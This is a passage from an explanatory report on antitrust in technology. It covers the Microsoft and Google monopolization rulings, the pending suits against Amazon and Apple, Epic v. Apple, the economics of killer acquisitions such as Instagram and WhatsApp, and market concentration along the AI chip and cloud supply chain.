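Apple depended on Microsoft for the Macintosh version of Office. After Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, raised the possibility of canceling it, Apple made Internet Explorer its default browser. Intel stopped helping Sun with Java after Microsoft threatened to support technology from Intel's competitor AMD. An internal Microsoft document listed "Kill cross-platform Java" as a goal. Microsoft also gave developers Java tools that produced programs that ran only on Windows, while leading them to believe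 the programs would run anywhere.

The government lost two other claims. Judge Jackson had found that Microsoft also tried to monopolize browsers, but the appeals court reversed him because the plaintiffs had neither defined a browser market nor shown that it was hard to enter.

Jackson had also condemned the tie between Windows and Internet Explorer under a rule that treats some ties as illegal without weighing their benefits. The rule applies only if customers want the two products separately. The D.C. Circuit thought this test unfair to a company that combines two products for the first time, as the first carmaker to include a starter motor did, because customers will have been buying them separately until then. Makers of competing operating systems also included browsers, although they had no monopoly to protect. The judges sent the claim back so that the tie's harms could be weighed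 against its benefits, but the Justice Department dropped it in September 2001, and no court ever decided whether the tie was good or bad for browser users.

### Proving harm to a young rival

Jackson had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to operating systems if Microsoft had not acted against them. Microsoft argued that the monopolization claim should fail because, given this finding, nobody had shown that its conduct had preserved its monopoly.

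The D.C. Circuit required less, asking whether excluding young rivals could reasonably contribute significantly to maintaining a monopoly, and whether Navigator and Java were real threats when Microsoft acted. It answered yes to both. Microsoft's lawyer had told the judges that a company like Netscape, founded in 1994, could be "a potentially lethal competitor to Windows" by mid-1995.

The judges called this test "rather edentulous," or toothless, but reasoned that nobody can reconstruct how a product would have developed without the exclusion, and that a stricter test would encourage monopolists to attack rivals before those rivals could prove themselves. It is fair for the company that caused the uncertainty to bear the consequences. But a firm can lose under this test even if it would have kept its monopoly anyway, so the court wanted clearer evidence of lost competition before breaking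 a company up.

### Google's default contracts

In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results by paying Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others under contracts for default placement. About half of American searches went through devices and browsers covered by the contracts, and another 20 percent went through copies of Chrome that users installed themselves, for which Google needed no contract.

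The D.C. Circuit had said that exclusive contracts usually have to close off roughly 40 or 50 percent of a market to violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, and that less may be enough against a monopolist under section 2. Google's contracts reached the usual range if they counted as exclusive. Google said they didn't, because anyone can change the default or visit another search engine. Mehta considered them exclusive in practice because few people do either.

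One piece of evidence for the power of defaults was that Bing handled about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. This probably exaggerates their effect, since people who dislike Bing may avoid Edge. Google's own forecast is stronger evidence. In 2020, the company expected to lose 60 to 80 percent of its iPhone searches if Apple replaced it as the default.

Mehta found that the contracts deprived rivals of the searches and advertising revenue they needed to improve, and gave them less reason to invest. Google argued that the payments support browser makers and help customers get a good search engine immediately. Mehta did not think those benefits required exclusivity.

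Google's main defense is that it won the contracts by offering the best product. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument on appeal that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine, and Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to switch to Bing. That testimony supports Google's claim about quality, but it also suggests that Google faced little competition for the contract, which makes it odd that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. One explanation is that Google was also paying Apple not to build its own search engine.

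Bidding for an exclusive contract can also favor a monopolist whose product is no better than its rival's. In the earlier model of a software market, a monopolist earned $90 million before development costs, while two competing firms earned $40 million each. A contract that keeps the second firm out is therefore worth $50 million to the monopolist, while the second firm can bid at most the $40 million it would earn by entering, so it loses. If winning the contract would instead give the second firm the whole market, both firms could bid up to $90 million, and the better product might win. Google's contracts are closer to the first case, because a rival that won Apple's default would still compete with Google everywhere else.

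The appeal is before the court that decided the Microsoft case. All of its eligible judges took part in that decision, so an ordinary panel of three can't overrule it. Google will therefore probably do better to argue that Mehta misapplied the causation test than to attack the test itself. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government, which is also appealing, wants the judges to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others.

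### Google's advertising tools

Google owns DoubleClick for Publishers, the leading ad server for website publishers, and AdX, the leading exchange for auctioning their advertising space. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* describes the government's claim that publishers had to use Google's ad server to access AdX.

Suppose a newspaper earns $1 million a year from online advertising and would lose $200,000 of it without bids from AdX, Google's ad exchange. It won't switch to another company's ad server unless the new one is worth at least $200,000 a year more to it than Google's, and few rivals could offer that much. Tying AdX to Google's ad server can therefore protect a mediocre ad server as long as publishers need the exchange.

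Judge Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that this was an unlawful tie. Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Judge Rules Google Monopolized Digital Advertising Tech* quotes her finding that Google had exercised "coercive power" over publishers. She also ruled that Google had monopolized the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges, partly through auction rules that favored AdX. One such rule, Last Look, let AdX see the best competing bid before making its own, so it could beat a rival exchange's $2.00 bid for a space with a bid of $2.01. Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) reports that the government lost its claim about a third market, for advertisers' tools, because it had not proved that the market existed.

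Google says publishers choose its tools because they are simple, cheap and effective. ITIF's *Ad Tech Decision Against Google Rests on Shaky Legal Reasoning* (2025) denies that there was a tie, arguing that real-time access to AdX is a design decision about how Google's exchange works with rival ad servers rather than a separate product. On that view, Brinkema should have applied the law on refusals to deal, which the Supreme Court's *Trinko* ruling made very favorable to defendants.

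ITIF's objection shows how much can depend on the label, since almost any tie between two programs can be redescribed as a decision not to make one work with another company's version of the other. But Google was also setting conditions for publishers, who were its own customers, whereas *Trinko* concerned a company's duty to help rivals. The Microsoft ruling doesn't give design decisions complete protection either. The judges were skeptical of claims that a new design harms competition, but they still condemned the mixing of browser and Windows code because Microsoft couldn't explain its purpose.

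ITIF has a stronger argument when it questions how the tie harmed competition between exchanges, since the tie used AdX's strength to protect the ad server. One possible answer is that publishers using Google's ad server held their auctions under rules that Google wrote, such as Last Look. ITIF also argues that an exchange serves publishers and advertisers in the same transaction, so under *American Express* the government should have had to prove harm to both sides taken together.

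Google is appealing. Publishers suing the company in New York have asked the judge there not to postpone their trial during the appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

### The suits against Amazon and Apple

The government's monopolization claims against Amazon and Apple are only allegations. In September 2026, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* described both trials as "still ahead."

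The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that it has monopolies in online superstores, which serve shoppers, and in marketplace services, which it sells to outside merchants. According to their complaint, Amazon searches the web for lower prices and punishes merchants who offer them, for example by removing the button shoppers normally use to buy the product. Amazon dropped its written most-favored-customer terms in the United States in 2019, but the FTC believes these penalties have the same effect. The plaintiffs also allege that merchants must in practice buy Amazon's warehousing and delivery to qualify for its Prime program. This resembles a tie, and it raises the cost of selling on several marketplaces for merchants who would prefer to ship every order from one warehouse.

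Amazon replies that no sensible shop promotes an overpriced product, that merchants can ship their goods in other ways, and that the FTC's market definitions leave out physical stores, where people still do most of their shopping. Merchants' records should show whether they responded to Amazon's policy by charging less on Amazon, as Amazon's argument implies, or by charging more everywhere else, as the FTC's argument implies. Some may have done both. A federal judge in Seattle let most of the case go forward in 2024 and later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

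The Justice Department and more than a dozen states sued Apple in March 2024. They allege that Apple makes it harder to leave the iPhone by restricting products that would work equally well on other phones. Their examples include cloud gaming services, digital wallets, smartwatches from other companies, and "super apps" that combine many services. The theory is similar to the one in the Microsoft case, since a super app, like Navigator, could make the underlying operating system less important. The government puts Apple's share of American smartphone revenue at more than 65 percent.

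Apple says it designed these restrictions to protect privacy and security, competes hard with Samsung and Google, and has no duty to open its technology to rivals. The last point may be the government's biggest obstacle, because much of the complaint concerns access Apple never gave, whereas Microsoft's worst conduct involved contracts, threats and deception. A judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, but the parties must still finish gathering evidence before a trial.

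### Epic Games and the App Store

Epic, which makes the game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over its control of app distribution and its commission of up to 30 percent on purchases inside apps. Apple defeated the federal antitrust claims. In 2023 an appeals court accepted that Apple's restrictions improved security and privacy. Like the judges in the Microsoft case, it refused to find a tie involving platform software illegal without weighing the benefits. Epic won only under California's unfair competition law. The trial judge found that Apple had violated that law by barring developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay, and she ordered Apple to let developers link to their own payment pages.

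Apple complied by allowing the links but charging a commission on the purchases that followed. Steptoe's *United States v. Google* reports that the commission was 27 percent and that Epic accused Apple of not complying in good faith. On a $10 purchase, a developer would pay Apple $2.70 instead of $3.00. If processing the payment cost another 30 cents, the developer would save nothing by using a link.

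In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December, but thought Apple might be entitled to some payment. Apple maintains that a company can't be in contempt for charging a fee the order didn't mention. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the dispute, with argument due in January 2027. Apple's victory on the federal antitrust claims is already final, so the justices will consider the California order and its enforcement, not whether Apple is a monopolist.

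### Whether the leaders would have won anyway

Courts have found that Microsoft illegally excluded competitors and that Google did so in two separate cases, though the Google rulings are subject to appeal. These findings are strong evidence that leading firms used exclusion, but weaker evidence that exclusion kept them dominant, because the causation test in the Microsoft case doesn't require proof of that.

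Microsoft already had more than 90 percent of the PC operating system market when it began its campaign against Netscape, so the campaign can't have made Windows dominant, though it may have kept it dominant. The later shift to browser-based software took many years, required much faster internet connections, and has not ended Microsoft's majority. Netscape might have sped up that shift without ever threatening the majority.

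Google's own forecast allows a rough estimate of the effect on its market share. Apple's default settings accounted for about 28 percent of American searches. If Google had lost 60 to 80 percent of those, its overall share would have fallen by about 17 to 22 percentage points, from 89 percent to around 70 percent, a large loss that would still have left it well ahead. The search experiment's model gave a similar figure, 76 percent, for attentive and well-informed desktop users. Neither estimate includes the improvements a rival might have made over ten years with more revenue and data, which are the main reason to think exclusion mattered.

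With stricter enforcement, courts could at least have considered the question earlier. In 2012 FTC staff recommended suing Google over several practices, including exclusive agreements to supply search on other companies' websites, but the commissioners decided against it. In advertising technology, the answer also depends on Google's 2008 purchase of DoubleClick, through which it acquired its ad server. The FTC had allowed the merger, and Judge Brinkema rejected the government's claim that the purchase itself was anticompetitive.

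## Acquisitions of competitors and young rivals

Google got its leading ad server by buying DoubleClick, and the other large technology firms also bought some of their best-known products. In *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, Koski, Kässi and Braesemann (2026) count more than 950 acquisitions by Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and IBM up to the end of 2021. Critics object mainly to purchases of rivals and of nascent competitors, young firms that could become serious rivals.

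### Why a monopolist outbids other buyers

Suppose a monopolist earns 100, and a start-up has a finished product that would compete with the monopolist's. If the start-up enters the market, each firm will earn 35, for a total of only 70, because competition lowers prices. The monopolist would therefore lose 65 from entry, while the start-up is worth 35 to its owners, or to an outsider who would run it as a competitor. A sale to the monopolist at any price between 35 and 65 leaves both sides better off. At 50, the owners get 15 more than they would by staying independent and the monopolist keeps 50 instead of 35, but customers lose the lower prices that competition would have brought.

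A monopolist can outbid an outsider for a start-up even if it is no better at running the business. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made a similar argument about patents in 1982.

The purchase is still profitable if the start-up has only a one-in-ten chance of becoming a rival, because the monopolist's expected loss is 6.5 and the start-up is worth 3.5. But a judge who asked whether the start-up would probably have become a rival would have to answer no.

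Buying rivals is less profitable where entry is easy. Even at the lowest price of 35 each, a monopolist that had to buy two start-ups would keep only 30, less than the 35 it would have earned by competing with one of them.

### Killing a product, running it or adding it

Suppose the start-up's product is unfinished and finishing it would cost 20. An independent owner would spend 20 to earn 35. The monopolist already sells to most of the same customers, so the product would add only 10 to its profit, and it would rather shelve the product than finish it. The monopolist may still pay a high price for the start-up, because the purchase prevents a loss of 65. Buying a firm to stop the development of its competing product is called a killer acquisition.

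If the product would add 30, the monopolist would finish it, and customers would get the product but not the competition. Many people call these purchases "killer acquisitions" too. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) notes that some economists and lawyers use the term for a purchase made to shut down a product, while others use it for any purchase that frees the buyer from a rival's pressure. The European consumer association BEUC asked the European Commission to investigate whether Google's purchase of Fitbit was a killer acquisition, although Google went on selling Fitbit's activity trackers.

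A firm can also buy a complement, a product that people use together with its own, as Google did when it bought DoubleClick, whose ad server complemented Google's advertising business. Such a purchase can make both products work better, and it doesn't remove a direct competitor. But the buyer may withhold the complement from its rivals or offer it to them on worse terms.

A product's survival or closure is therefore poor evidence by itself of whether an acquisition did harm. An acquirer may keep a product running after eliminating the competition it offered, or close one that was never a competitive threat.

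### Which deals companies must report

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of a deal above a certain value, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The threshold rises with the size of the economy, and went from $92 million in 2021 to $126.4 million in 2025. Deals worth up to about four times the threshold must be reported only if the companies also have enough revenue or assets. A start-up with a popular free app may have too little of either, so a firm could have bought it for $300 million in 2021 without notifying the agencies. The law also exempts some deals, including certain purchases of foreign companies.

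An unreported deal can still be illegal, and the agencies can sue over it later if they learn of it. In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list the deals they had completed from 2010 to 2019 without notifying the agencies. The FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021) counted 616 such deals worth at least $1 million, excluding patent purchases and the hiring of whole teams.

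| Value of the deal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 145 | 24% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 93 | 15% |
| $10 million to $25 million | 162 | 26% |
| $25 million to $50 million | 84 | 14% |
| $50 million to the reporting threshold | 38 | 6% |
| Above the threshold | 94 | 15% |

The 94 largest deals went unreported because the companies were too small under the second test or because an exemption applied. Nine more would have crossed the threshold if the law had counted later payments to founders and key employees. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the firms had been able to make these purchases "largely outside of our purview," according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Releases Report on Unreported Acquisitions by Major US Tech Companies*. According to Hogan Lovells' *FTC publishes report summarizing findings from study of unreported Big Tech acquisitions*,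 she and fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra thought the results showed that the reporting rules needed to change.

The study does not establish how many of the 616 companies competed with their buyers. At least 39 percent were less than five years old, which fits the concern about nascent competitors. But where buyers reported how many non-sales employees joined them, the number was usually ten or fewer, so many of these deals may mainly have been a way to hire engineers. More than three-quarters of the deals barred founders and key staff from competing with the buyer. These terms stop founders from starting another rival, but they also protect the buyer from paying for a team that soon leaves.

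European notification rules traditionally depend on revenue, which young companies often lack. Germany has added a threshold of €400 million based on the price of the deal, and Austria has added one of €200 million. These thresholds would miss most purchases like those in the FTC's study, two-thirds of which cost less than $25 million. The European Commission tried to fill the gap by accepting referrals from countries that could not review a deal themselves, but the EU's highest court stopped this in 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a maker of cancer tests.

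### Killer acquisitions of drugs

The best evidence of killer acquisitions comes from the drug industry, where researchers can follow each product's development through public records and tell which products treat the same condition in the same way. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) did this for more than 35,000 projects and found that buyers were 23.4 percent less likely to continue developing a drug if it overlapped with their own products.

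Cunningham and colleagues found that acquired drug projects were less likely to be developed if they overlapped with the buyer's own products. The gap was largest when the buyer faced little competition or its patents had long to run, because it then had the most to lose from a new drug. Deals with such overlaps also clustered just below the threshold for notifying the authorities. They estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions, about 50 a year, were killer acquisitions, made to stop a future competitor's product from being developed.

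The researchers inferred that share from the lack of continued development, and no record shows why a company dropped a particular drug. Even a company with plenty of competition might drop one of two similar projects to avoid wasting money. But that would not explain why the deals cluster just below the threshold, and the researchers also tested and rejected the idea that buyers were selecting the best projects. The finding is strong evidence that killer acquisitions happen, but also that they are a small minority of drug acquisitions.

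### Discontinued apps and software

In *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, Gautier and Lamesch studied the 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. In most cases the product was no longer available under its original name, especially among the youngest companies. But they could identify only one purchase as a possible killer acquisition. They think the firms mostly wanted technology, patents or staff to use in their own products, as a substitute for doing the research themselves.

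Discontinuing a product matters less in software than in drugs. A drug that nobody develops helps no patient, but engineers can build a discontinued app's best feature into another program within months.

Pauline Affeldt and Reinhold Kesler studied apps on Google's Play Store. According to Gautier's *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products*, they found that the five firms discontinued half of the apps they bought and that the remaining apps collected more data about their users. Collecting more data can harm users of a free app as a price increase would, though it may also fund improvements. Koski and colleagues report that Affeldt and Kesler also found that developers of competing apps innovated less and released fewer updates after the purchase. This finding is closer to evidence of harm, because those developers still had their own staff and code.

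More recent figures suggest that acquired AI products are discontinued even more often. Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, found that the same five firms had discontinued 46 of the 56 AI products they acquired between 2015 and 2021, or 82 percent, compared with 61 percent across all industries. The 61 percent figure counts 29 products whose fate is unknown as surviving. Excluding them raises it to 67 percent and narrows the gap from 21 percentage points to 15. AI start-ups may also have been more likely to fail regardless of who owned them.

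The firms now buy far fewer start-ups. Bottan and Gautier count purchases of companies up to three years old with no more than 50 employees, and find 62 from 2015 to 2017 but only 5 from 2022 to July 2025. One possible reason is fear of antitrust action. Another is that a firm can now get a start-up's staff and technology without buying the company.

Studies of patents disagree about what buyers do with the technology. *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, a 2025 OECD study of 60 countries from 2001 to 2021, found that start-ups patented less after a purchase and that buyers did not patent more to make up for it. However, firms tend to buy start-ups at their most inventive, so some decline was likely anyway. Laureen de Barsy and Axel Gautier, whom Koski and colleagues cite, found that the large technology firms often patented more after an acquisition.

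Innovation can also fade after an acquisition without anyone intending it. *Slack Acquisitions*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, considers this harder to deal with than the deliberate killing of innovation. An antitrust agency could hardly prove in advance that a buyer would neglect what it bought.

Ginger Jin, Mario Leccese and Liad Wagman compared the five firms with other leading buyers of technology companies, using a detailed classification of what each acquired company did. According to Koski and colleagues' summary, the five firms' purchases were not systematically more harmful than those of other large buyers, though they differed in scope. This is evidence against treating all Big Tech purchases as suspect. It is weaker evidence about the few purchases that might have mattered most, because an average over hundreds of deals would hide their effects.

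Ivaldi, Petit and Unekbas studied individual deals that the European Commission had reviewed and found none that eliminated the product, weakened competitors or reduced entry. Their sample is small and includes only deals large enough to attract a review, where the buyer was least likely to discard the product. According to the Network Law Review, a broader study by Oliver Latham and colleagues covered 409 acquisitions from 2009 to 2020 and found only a few that might qualify as killer acquisitions. Killer acquisitions in the strict sense are probably rare among large technology firms' purchases.

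### The kill zone

Acquisitions might also affect start-ups that nobody buys. Some investors say they avoid funding start-ups in a "kill zone" of businesses close to a dominant firm's own. This is puzzling at first, because a rich potential buyer should make a start-up more attractive to investors.

Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan (2020), in *Kill Zone*, offer an explanation based on early users. A new platform needs developers to adapt their apps to it. In their model, a developer does so if

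(1 + *m*)*q* > *s*,

where *s* is the one-time cost of adapting, *q* is the expected benefit in each period, and 1 + *m* is the number of periods before the dominant platform buys the new one. After the purchase, the buyer builds the improvement into its own platform and every app works with it at no extra cost. Suppose adapting costs 30 and brings 10 a year. A developer who expects the newcomer to stay independent for five years gains 50 and adapts. One who expects a purchase after a year gains only 10, and waits. With fewer apps the newcomer attracts fewer users, so it is worth less on its own and has to accept a lower price. Promising never to sell would help, but nobody would believe the promise, since selling is so profitable.

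Chicago Booth's *How Tech Giants Create Kill Zones* describes a study of nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018. The study used a data company's comparison of business descriptions to find similar start-ups, and measured venture investment in them as a share of all venture investment in software. Over the three years after a purchase, this share fell by more than 40 percent, and the start-ups' share of deals fell by more than 20 percent. After 178 large software acquisitions by other companies, investment grew by more than 40 percent. That contrast is somewhat misleading, because investment had been falling before those 178 purchases. Its average afterward was still below its average beforehand, though the drop was much smaller than after Google's and Facebook's purchases.

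Nine purchases is a very small sample. Investors might also have funded these start-ups hoping Google would buy one of them, then lost interest once it had chosen. To check for this, Zingales and colleagues repeated the test on start-ups only moderately similar to the one bought, and found a comparable drop. The early-user theory also seems to suit operating systems better than photo or messaging apps, which people can join without having to adapt anything.

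Other researchers have studied many more acquisitions. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer analyzed 32,367 venture deals and found that funding increased in the parts of the industry where big tech companies had bought start-ups. ITIF's *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023) presents this finding as a rebuttal to the kill zone argument, but an earlier summary of the research, *Effects of big tech acquisitions on start-up funding and innovation* (2021), describes the increase as temporary. By contrast, *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation* (Gugler, Szücs and Wohak, 2023) found a clear fall in investment that became smaller over time.

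| Study | Purchases | Change in venture funding |
|---|---|---|
| Zingales and colleagues | 9 by Google and Facebook, each above $500 million | Down more than 40 percent over three years |
| Prado and Bauer | 392 by five firms, 2010–2020 | Up, but only temporarily |
| Gugler and colleagues | Several hundred by five firms | Down, and less so in later years |
| Koski and colleagues | Six firms' first purchase in each product market, 2003–2021 | Down in the United States, and by 56 percent in the EU, over five years |

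The results conflict less than they seem to, because the increase Prado and Bauer found was short-lived, while Koski and colleagues followed each market for up to ten years. Koski and colleagues also found that the entry rate of new companies fell by more than 20 percent in both the United States and the EU, relative to similar markets where the large firms had made no acquisitions.

But the American markets where the large firms bought companies had attracted unusually many new companies and unusually high funding beforehand. Entry then fell to about the level of comparable markets, not clearly below it. The large firms may have bought into popular markets shortly before interest in them faded. Koski and colleagues reply that the two groups of markets had been moving in parallel before the purchases. Their stronger evidence is that funding in America, and both funding and entry in Europe,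 eventually fell below the comparison markets' levels.

Even a real decline in funding does not prove that purchases scare investors away. Koski and colleagues accept that investors may have been hoping to sell to a large firm and lost their likely buyer when it chose another company. If so, banning such purchases would reduce funding further.

### Buyouts as a reward for founders

Defenders of acquisitions say that many founders start companies because they hope to sell them to a large firm. Suppose the start-up in the first example would cost 40 to create. Nobody would create it to earn 35 as an independent competitor, but a founder who expected to sell it to the monopolist for 50 would. Economists call this entry for buyout. In *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, Bottan and Gautier cite research finding that selling to another company has become the main way for founders and investors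 to cash out.

Eisfeld (2024) estimated how acquisitions affect start-up entry in business software. She used product descriptions to identify which companies competed, then modeled how start-ups decide whether to enter. In her simulations, fewer start-ups would enter if the authorities blocked every start-up acquisition. According to Koski and colleagues, her study also found that the prospect of a sale makes entrants less diverse. Founders who want to sell have reason to build what the market leader would want to buy, and work by Kevin Bryan and Erik Hovenkamp suggests that they favor inventions that help the leader over those that would help a weaker competitor catch up.

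Blocking every acquisition is a much stricter policy than most critics propose. A founder barred from selling to the dominant firm can often sell to someone else. In the example, an outsider would still pay 35, so the rule removes only the extra 15 that the monopolist would pay to avoid competition. That 15 does bring one more start-up into existence, but customers gain little from a company whose purpose is to be bought and closed. They gain more if the buyer uses its ideas. Teh and Wang (2025) argue in *Startup acquisitions and merger policy* that killer acquisitions are probably less common than people think, and that looser merger control does not always encourage entry.

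Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen (2026) used a model of the whole American economy to estimate the overall effect of start-up acquisitions. Banning only killer acquisitions brought almost no benefit. A high tax on all purchases of start-ups worked better. Fewer people founded companies, but established firms did more of their own research and more start-up ideas reached the market. The best tax reduced acquisitions by more than half and brought a benefit equal to a permanent 0.48 percent rise in consumption. This gain is modest and depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that purchases of start-ups can be too frequent even when few of them are killer acquisitions.

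### Instagram

Facebook agreed to buy Instagram in April 2012 for $1 billion in cash and shares. Instagram was a photo-sharing app with about 30 million users and no revenue, and investors had just valued it at $500 million. Facebook could have paid more than that to avoid competition, or because Instagram was worth more to a company that already sold advertising.

Documents that the House Antitrust Subcommittee obtained support the view that Facebook bought Instagram to neutralize a competitor, and also the view that it wanted to improve its own service. In February 2012 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote to its finance chief that apps like Instagram could become "very disruptive to us." The finance chief asked whether the aim was to neutralize a potential competitor, acquire talent or improve Facebook's service. Zuckerberg answered that it was a combination of neutralizing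 a competitor and improving the service, and that "what we're really buying is time." Within an hour he wrote again to say he had not meant that Facebook would buy companies to stop them from competing. Kevin Systrom, one of Instagram's founders, asked an investor whether Zuckerberg would go into "destroy mode" if he refused to sell.

The FTC investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram for about four months and closed the case in August 2012 without acting. Britain's Office of Fair Trading also cleared the purchase that month. The OFT treated Instagram mainly as one of several photo apps and saw little evidence that it would become a strong competitor for advertising. That description was reasonable in 2012, but Zuckerberg was concerned about what Instagram's network might become.

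Instagram passed a billion monthly users in 2018. Meta says it made this growth possible by providing servers, protection against spam and an advertising system. Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom testified in 2025 that Facebook had given Instagram too few employees because Zuckerberg saw its growth as a threat to the main Facebook app. Facebook launched its own photo app, Facebook Camera, in 2012 and withdrew it in 2014. Some economists call this kind of deal a reverse killer acquisition, because the buyer ends its own project instead of the one it bought.

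Snapchat gives a rough idea of how Instagram might have fared if it had stayed independent. Snapchat's founders turned down a $3 billion offer from Facebook in 2013. The app has attracted hundreds of millions of users, but its owner lost money every year from 2017 through 2024. Instagram might have struggled too. However, Instagram added to Snapchat's problems by copying its disappearing "stories" in 2016, so Snapchat might have done better if Facebook had not owned Instagram.

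An independent Instagram would quite likely have remained a serious competitor to Facebook, because it was already popular and growing quickly when Facebook bought it. It is less certain that its users would have been better off. Judge Boasberg did not have to decide that question, because he ruled in 2025 that Meta had no monopoly.

### WhatsApp

Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, a messaging app, for $19 billion in February 2014. WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users and 55 employees, and had earned roughly $10 million the year before. Facebook had been following WhatsApp's growth through Onavo, an app it bought in 2013 that recorded which other apps people used. Facebook's executives worried that a messaging app might grow into a full social network.

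The FTC let Facebook buy WhatsApp without a long investigation like the one it had given Instagram. WhatsApp's revenue was too small for automatic review by the European Commission, but Facebook asked the Commission to examine the deal so that it would not have to deal with several countries separately. The Commission approved the deal in October 2014, reasoning that WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger were not close competitors and that people could easily use several messaging apps. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for wrongly saying that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts, but added that correct information would not have changed its decision.

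The case that WhatsApp would have become a rival is weaker than the case for Instagram. Its founders disliked advertising and promised "no ads, no games, no gimmicks," which is hard to reconcile with a plan to build another Facebook. They might have changed their minds, or sold to another large company that wanted a social network. Users gained from the purchase, since WhatsApp dropped its fee of about a dollar a year in 2016, but they may have lost a large service that competed by protecting their privacy.

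### Blocking a purchase on a forecast

An official who blocks a purchase because the start-up might become a rival will often be wrong, since successes like Instagram are easier to pick out in hindsight. In 2013, a year after Facebook bought Instagram, Yahoo paid $1.1 billion for Tumblr, a blogging network that was also popular with young people. Tumblr reportedly sold for less than $3 million in 2019.

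Blocking purchases of start-ups can be worthwhile even if most of those start-ups would never have become major rivals. Suppose officials review 20 purchases, and one of the start-ups would have become a rival worth $10 billion to customers. Each of the other 19 purchases would improve the buyer's products by $200 million. Blocking all 20 gains $10 billion and loses $3.8 billion. If the improvements are worth $600 million each, the loss is $11.4 billion, and officials should allow all 20. Nobody knows the real figures, but a start-up's low chance of success does not by itself make its purchase harmless.

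American judges have wanted more certainty than this. In 2022 the FTC sued to stop Meta from buying Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app, arguing that Meta would otherwise have built a competing app. The judge refused to block the deal because the FTC had not shown a "reasonable probability" that Meta would have done so, which he took to mean a chance noticeably above 50 percent. A company with a one-in-ten chance of becoming a rival would fall far short of that standard.

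The FTC challenged the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases under monopolization law rather than merger law. Under the Microsoft ruling, plaintiffs in monopolization cases need less proof of what a young rival might have become. But monopolization law applies only to firms with monopoly power, so it can't stop a large company without that power from buying a start-up that would have challenged it.

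## Concentration and entry in AI chips, cloud computing and models

Whether an AI company has monopoly power depends largely on its place in a long supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture processors designed by other companies. It then packages the processors with fast memory to make AI accelerators, which do most of the computing in AI. Cloud companies fill data centers with accelerators and rent out computing time. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that time to train foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. They also use it for inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Other companies pay for inference and build products on it, such as coding tools. Google works at several of these stages, designing accelerators, running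 a cloud, training models and selling applications.

### Concentration at each layer

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration along this chain using figures as of July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | Largest developer, 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three largest companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Three largest companies, 74% | 2,030 |
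| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three makers, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | One company, about 86% | Not given, but at least 7,396 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |

The company with 86 percent of accelerators must be Nvidia, and its share alone adds 7,396 points (86²) to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for that market. Only models and cloud computing fall below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the American merger guidelines. Akimitsu argues that the public debate has therefore focused on the wrong end of the supply chain.

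These layers are steps in production, and a court might define the markets differently. In the United Kingdom, for example, Amazon's and Microsoft's shares of rented computing infrastructure are enough to put the HHI at 1,800 or more. The packaging figure covers a technique known by TSMC's trade name, so a broader market would probably be less concentrated. There is little doubt about ASML, because no other company sells a comparable machine.

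A monopoly over an input raises the cost of the final product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If accelerators make up half the cost of training a model, a 20 percent increase in their price raises the training cost by 10 percent. The metal gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large increase in its price would barely change that cost, but a chipmaker that could not get any would have to stop production. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

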